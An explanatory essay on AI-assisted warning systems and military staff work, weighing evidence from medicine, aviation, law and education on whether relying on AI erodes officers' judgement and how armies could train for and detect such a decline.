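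Some warnings leave no time for human judgement. In December 2025 the US Geological Survey's automated system sent phones in Nevada and California an alert about a magnitude 5.9 earthquake that hadn't happened. If a person had to approve each alert, the shaking would often arrive first. Engineers and officials therefore have to oversee such a system beforehand, by setting how much evidence it needs to send an alert, much as officers have to choose a Patriot battery's mode before an attack.

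Officials have days to decide how to respond to a hurricane, so they can use a forecast that shows its uncertainty. The National Hurricane Center's cone is made of circles along the predicted track, each wide enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors from the past five years. In the Atlantic in 2026, the three-day circle had a radius of 95 nautical miles. At any given forecast time, the storm's centre has about a one in three chance of being outside its circle, and dangerous wind and water can reach much further. The cone is also no wider for a storm that is unusually hard to predict.

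AI could improve on this. The models run so quickly that Hogsett expects forecasters may soon have thousands of possible outcomes for each storm. Officials could then see, for example, that the storm hits Florida in most runs but Louisiana in a substantial minority. An AI-written summary that reported only the average track would leave out the second possibility, and might place the most likely landfall between the two states.

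### What the neighbours know

A good forecast doesn't show whether people can get out. Local crews may know that a road floods long before the river gauge gives warning, or that a bridge on the recommended route can't carry a fire engine. They may know who has no car, who depends on an oxygen machine, and who works nights and will sleep through the siren.

Planners can write some of this down. After Katrina, surveys found that many people had stayed partly because they wouldn't abandon their pets, and in 2006 Congress required state and local emergency plans to provide for animals. Counties can also keep lists of residents who need transport. But lists go out of date, and people who distrust the authorities may refuse to be on them.

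It is harder to write down how to persuade someone to evacuate. A farmer may refuse until somebody offers to move the cattle, and an elderly man may open his door to the volunteer fire chief he has known for thirty years but not to a soldier from another state. A program that predicts refusals from age and income might help officials decide which streets to visit first, but it wouldn't help them choose whom to send.

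Before approving an AI-drafted evacuation plan, an incident commander could spend ten minutes reviewing the routes with a road foreman, a nurse and someone from each neighbourhood. Outside rescue crews could also bring a local person, who would take up a seat in the boat but may save them an hour of searching empty houses.

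## Will officers still gain experience if AI does the staff work?

Military officers get much of their judgement from staff work that software is beginning to do for them. Because they change jobs every two or three years, they have to acquire that judgement faster than a volunteer fire chief, who can get to know a district by answering its calls for thirty years.

### How officers learn to judge

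An American army officer usually starts with a platoon of about 40 soldiers, commands a company after roughly six years and may get a battalion after about 17. Officers spend many of the years in between on staffs.

A young intelligence officer with the brigade at the river might estimate that the enemy needs four hours to bring up its bridging equipment. Her boss asks how she knows, and they find that she measured the road but forgot that the trucks must pass through a town with narrow streets. She changes the estimate to six hours, and the trucks take seven. After fifty estimates like this, she will think of the narrow streets without being asked, and may notice when somebody else has forgotten them.

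In peacetime, officers depend on exercises to find out whether their plans would have worked. At the US Army's combat training centres, such as the one at Fort Polk, a visiting brigade fights a resident force that plays the enemy. Coaches then go over what the brigade planned, what happened and why. The US Navy's experience over Vietnam suggests how valuable such practice can be. Its pilots had been shooting down two to four enemy aircraft for each one they lost. In 1969 the Navy opened Topgun, a school where pilots fought instructors who flew like the enemy and then reviewed every mistake. When the air war resumed, the Navy's ratio rose to about twelve to one, while the Air Force, which had no such school, hardly improved. Better equipment may explain part of the difference.

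| How officers learn | What AI may take away | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting estimates and orders | Most first drafts, and the mistakes officers make in them | Good examples to study |
| Correction by a senior officer | Many of the occasions for it, if the draft already looks right | Comments on a draft within seconds |
| Arguing over a plan | The argument, if the staff starts from a finished plan | Objections that nobody in the room has raised |
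| Exercises | Little | Many more small war games |
| Seeing plans fail | Little, though a failure may teach less if software made the plan | A record of what each officer predicted |
| Leading soldiers | Almost nothing | Little |

The most important experience officers lose may be writing first drafts. Cline (2026) describes a "bootstrapping problem" for young lawyers, who need expertise to review a document but used to gain that expertise by drafting. The section chiefs at Fort Polk who caught the AI's reversed phase lines had presumably drawn many phase lines themselves, which is practice that a lieutenant who starts out as a reviewer would lack.

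Junior officers may also lose their staff jobs altogether. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites research on robotic surgery, which let the expert at the console operate with less help from trainees. The approved way of learning stopped working for trainees, though some found other ways to learn. If 20 people with Maven can do the targeting work that once took 2,000, an army will have far fewer junior posts in which to train the next head of the targeting cell.

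On the other hand, AI could provide much more practice. A battalion commander may go through a training centre only once in the job, but could fight several short battles against a program in an evening. Yao reports that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. That is a small gain, since a player who improves by 11 points can expect to score about 51.6% against a former equal. Chess also has the same rules in training and in the match, whereas a real enemy may fight differently from a simulated one. An officer could therefore become very good at beating the program without becoming much better at fighting a real enemy.

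In the early 2000s, the US Army tried a course called Think Like a Commander. Captains studied short tactical scenarios, listed what they would consider and compared their lists with those of experts. They identified more of the experts' points in later scenarios, even though they had less time. An LLM could write hundreds of such scenarios, but experienced officers would still have to decide what belongs on the experts' lists.

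### Doctors and pilots

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from Polish doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced software to mark suspicious spots on the screen. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the later period. All 19 doctors were experienced, averaging nearly 28 years in the profession.

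The study was observational, and other things changed besides the software. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the second period, below their rate before the AI was introduced. That gap could be due to chance, but it may be a sign that something besides the doctors' skill had changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

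A longer study, described in the medical journal editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, found no decline. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better even without the software, and the weaker ones neither improved nor declined. But the research team included developers of the software, and none of the doctors were beginners. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

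If the Polish decline was real, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to forget what adenomas look like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the AI. An analyst who watches drone video could easily develop the same habit, because the work is similar. The study has less bearing on commanders, who rarely scan images. It also did not test how beginners learn.

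Airline pilots are a closer comparison in one respect. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

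Commanders also have to know where everything is and what should happen next, so the result is a reason to worry about officers who stop working out the situation for themselves. But 16 pilots are a small sample, and the study can't show how much skill they had lost because nobody had tested them before they began using automation. Airlines also test their pilots regularly in simulators, whereas a commander may go years without a comparable test.

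### Lawyers who draft with AI

Patent lawyers probably do the work closest to a staff officer's. They turn an inventor's notes into a long document in a fixed format, where a wrong word can be expensive. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 of them at 11 American firms for three months. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* that the researchers gave an AI drafting tool to two-thirds of the lawyers, chosen at random. Attorneys at another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used the tool.

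Lawyers using the tool wrote drafts that were 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90. All the lawyers then reviewed a patent application without AI. Among those with at least seven years' experience, lawyers who had used the tool did better than those who hadn't. Less experienced lawyers showed no average gain, and Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* describes their scores as more divided, with more strong ones and more low ones. The economist David Autor told Lichtenberg that AI made people's performance more equal but their skills less equal.

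The trial's evidence about junior lawyers is weak. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper, reports a gain of 0.45 standard deviations for senior lawyers, but notes that only 24 junior lawyers did the unaided review, 17 from the group with AI and seven from the group without it. A simple comparison of groups that small has a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the trial could have missed a gain among the juniors as large as the seniors' gain, or an equally large loss. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, adds that only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole study and that Google, which made the tool, paid for the study.

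If the pattern holds in headquarters, majors would benefit more than lieutenants. But patent lawyers work with the relevant facts on paper, and nobody is trying to deceive them. The study also lasted only three months, while officers take years to learn the job.

### Asking for answers or explanations

Shorter experiments have had mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems, gave some of them GPT-5 to help, and then took it away without warning. In the better controlled of two experiments, with 585 people in the final sample, those who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%.

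The experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and participants lost nothing by giving up. Officers whose network has just failed have much better reasons to keep trying. They might still struggle if they had relied on the software for all the thinking until then.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a topic such as gene editing and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards, and still had about three-quarters of that advantage a week later. The essays they then wrote without AI were also clearer and more relevant. *Coach not crutch* (2025) reports that people who practised writing with AI improved more by the next day than people who practised without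 it. People who only saw an AI-written cover letter did as well as those who had practised with the AI.

A good example can teach, at least when readers can see what makes it good, as they can with a cover letter. A young officer who studies a polished intelligence estimate, by contrast, will learn how an estimate should sound but may not learn which missing report should have worried its author.

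How much people learn while using AI seems to depend on what they ask it for. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied developers learning a new programming library. Yao reports that those with AI learned less on average, but those who asked it for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or fix the code did far worse. The developers chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place. Yao also describes a school experiment that varied the tool itself. Students with ordinary ChatGPT did 17% worse in a later mathematics exam taken without AI, but a version that gave hints avoided the loss. An army could give lieutenants a tool that asks questions about their draft before offering its own.

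### Would staffs begin to think alike?

Michael Hay, a psychologist at the US Army's leadership centre, warned in an article for the Modern War Institute that constant reliance on AI could erode soldiers' critical thinking. He also thinks that staffs using AI will produce similar plans, which an enemy could learn to predict, and that people will talk to each other less. He cites a NASA experiment in which some aircrews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews were more likely than crews with paper checklists to make the mistakes the cues suggested, and they discussed the situation less before acting.

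Suppose three brigade staffs study the same river, and all start with a draft from the same AI model. They could all make the same mistake, such as overlooking the southern ford. The division commander would then take their agreement as confirmation.

Research is mixed on whether AI makes people think alike. Yao cites a 2021 study in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but their answers more similar. People lost some of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked, so groups of them did far worse than groups without AI. That result would be especially harmful in a headquarters, where officers' value depends partly on their knowing different things. But Contractor and Reyes found that students who used AI wrote essays no more alike than those of students who didn't. Armies also deliberately make staffs think alike by teaching everyone the same doctrine, so that a battalion can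 guess what its neighbour will do when the radio fails, though this becomes dangerous when the staffs share a blind spot.

Supporters of AI in headquarters reply that officers can spend the time it saves on judgement. Contractor and Reyes offer some support, finding that students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that law students who used AI early in a project worked better and faster, with no apparent harm to their reasoning when they later worked without it. Some staff work, such as copying unit positions into a table, also teaches very little once an officer has done it many times.

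But students can decide how to spend a spare hour, whereas a commander may fill a staff officer's with another order. Spare time also helps only people who already have some judgement. An experienced major could spend the hour questioning the enemy estimate, but a new lieutenant might not know what to question.

### What military schools are doing

Courses on what AI can and can't do are the most common response. The Pentagon's 2020 AI education strategy set out different training for six groups of its people, from senior leaders to ordinary users. Such courses probably help people operate the tools, but there is little evidence that they prevent misplaced trust. In the West Point experiment, knowledge of AI did not predict which cadets would follow wrong advice.

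Staff colleges also let students plan with AI. Students at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting tested an LLM called Hermes in 2023, and the Army War College used another AI tool, Donovan, in its exercises in 2025. Instructors learned a lot from watching, but the trials had no comparison groups, so they can't show whether planning with AI improved students' judgement.

Other exercises take the technology away. Delaporte (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, argues that forces must practise both with and without AI, just as soldiers learn to use a map and compass in case GPS fails. The US Naval Academy similarly resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2015, after a gap of more than a decade. The case for such exercises is strong because an enemy will attack networks, but Delaporte reports no tests of how much practice officers need or how often.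 The results from the pilots suggest that officers should practise the thinking they would otherwise leave to the software, as well as manual tasks such as drawing the map overlay.

A fourth method is to give trainees deliberately wrong outputs. In the closest controlled test, in 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people, who were not officers, to run a simulated industrial process with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the program fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. Seeing these failures reduced complacency but didn't eliminate it.

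A staff college could easily copy this. An instructor could remove one important report from an AI-drafted summary each week and see who notices. Students should also get plenty of correct summaries, or they will learn to distrust them all. Hay wants the Army to run proper experiments at its combat training centres, varying how tired soldiers are and how the software presents its advice.

### How would an army notice a decline?

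Officers' documents might improve even if their judgement got worse, because better software would write them. The effect on senior commanders would also take years to appear. Today's colonels learned to plan without LLMs, but an American lieutenant who joined in 2026 will probably not command a battalion until about 2043.

Losing some skills would not matter. Officers no longer need to ride horses, and nobody should test them on formatting an order by hand if software does it reliably. They still need the judgement to notice a bad plan, work without the network and make the decisions the software can't.

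Yao's study of competitive programmers illustrates why records of practice may not show who has that judgement. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice website that does not prevent AI use. Yao could not see who used AI, so looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users who had not reached two elite contests that ban AI, those with stronger signs of AI use after ChatGPT's release improved somewhat more slowly. There was no clear difference among users who had reached the contests. At one contest, recent entrants whose practice had shifted further towards these signs tended to do better, although this could be due to chance.

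Yao's explanation is that people who use AI to learn can get through qualifying rounds held without it, while people who have it do their practice for them cannot. Likewise, if two captains had equally impressive AI-assisted orders, a promotion board couldn't tell which captain understood them. In 2020 the US Army began giving candidates for battalion command several days of tests, including a written one. An army could add to such tests one planning problem with AI and one without, because the people who plan best alone don't always work best with AI.

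Tests like these can rank officers, but a ranking won't show a general decline because it only compares officers with each other. To detect a decline, an army would have to give each year's officers equally difficult scenarios, keep the scenarios secret and have graders mark the answers without knowing which year they came from.

The test would also need a lot of answers. Suppose 100 battalion commanders take it each year, and the share who notice a hidden threat falls from 70% to 60%. A drop that large could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, the army would need about 350 commanders in each group. Giving each commander ten different problems would help a lot, but less than testing ten times as many commanders, because some commanders will do better on all ten.

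Outages also offer a chance to test what people have learned from working with AI. Yao cites a study of call-centre workers who had been using an AI assistant. When the assistant stopped working, they still handled customers faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned something from it. Networks fail in military exercises too, sometimes because the opposing force jams them. Coaches could record how well each staff plans during these outages and compare the results with those of staffs that have never used AI. They would need to start soon, because there will be fewer such staffs every year.
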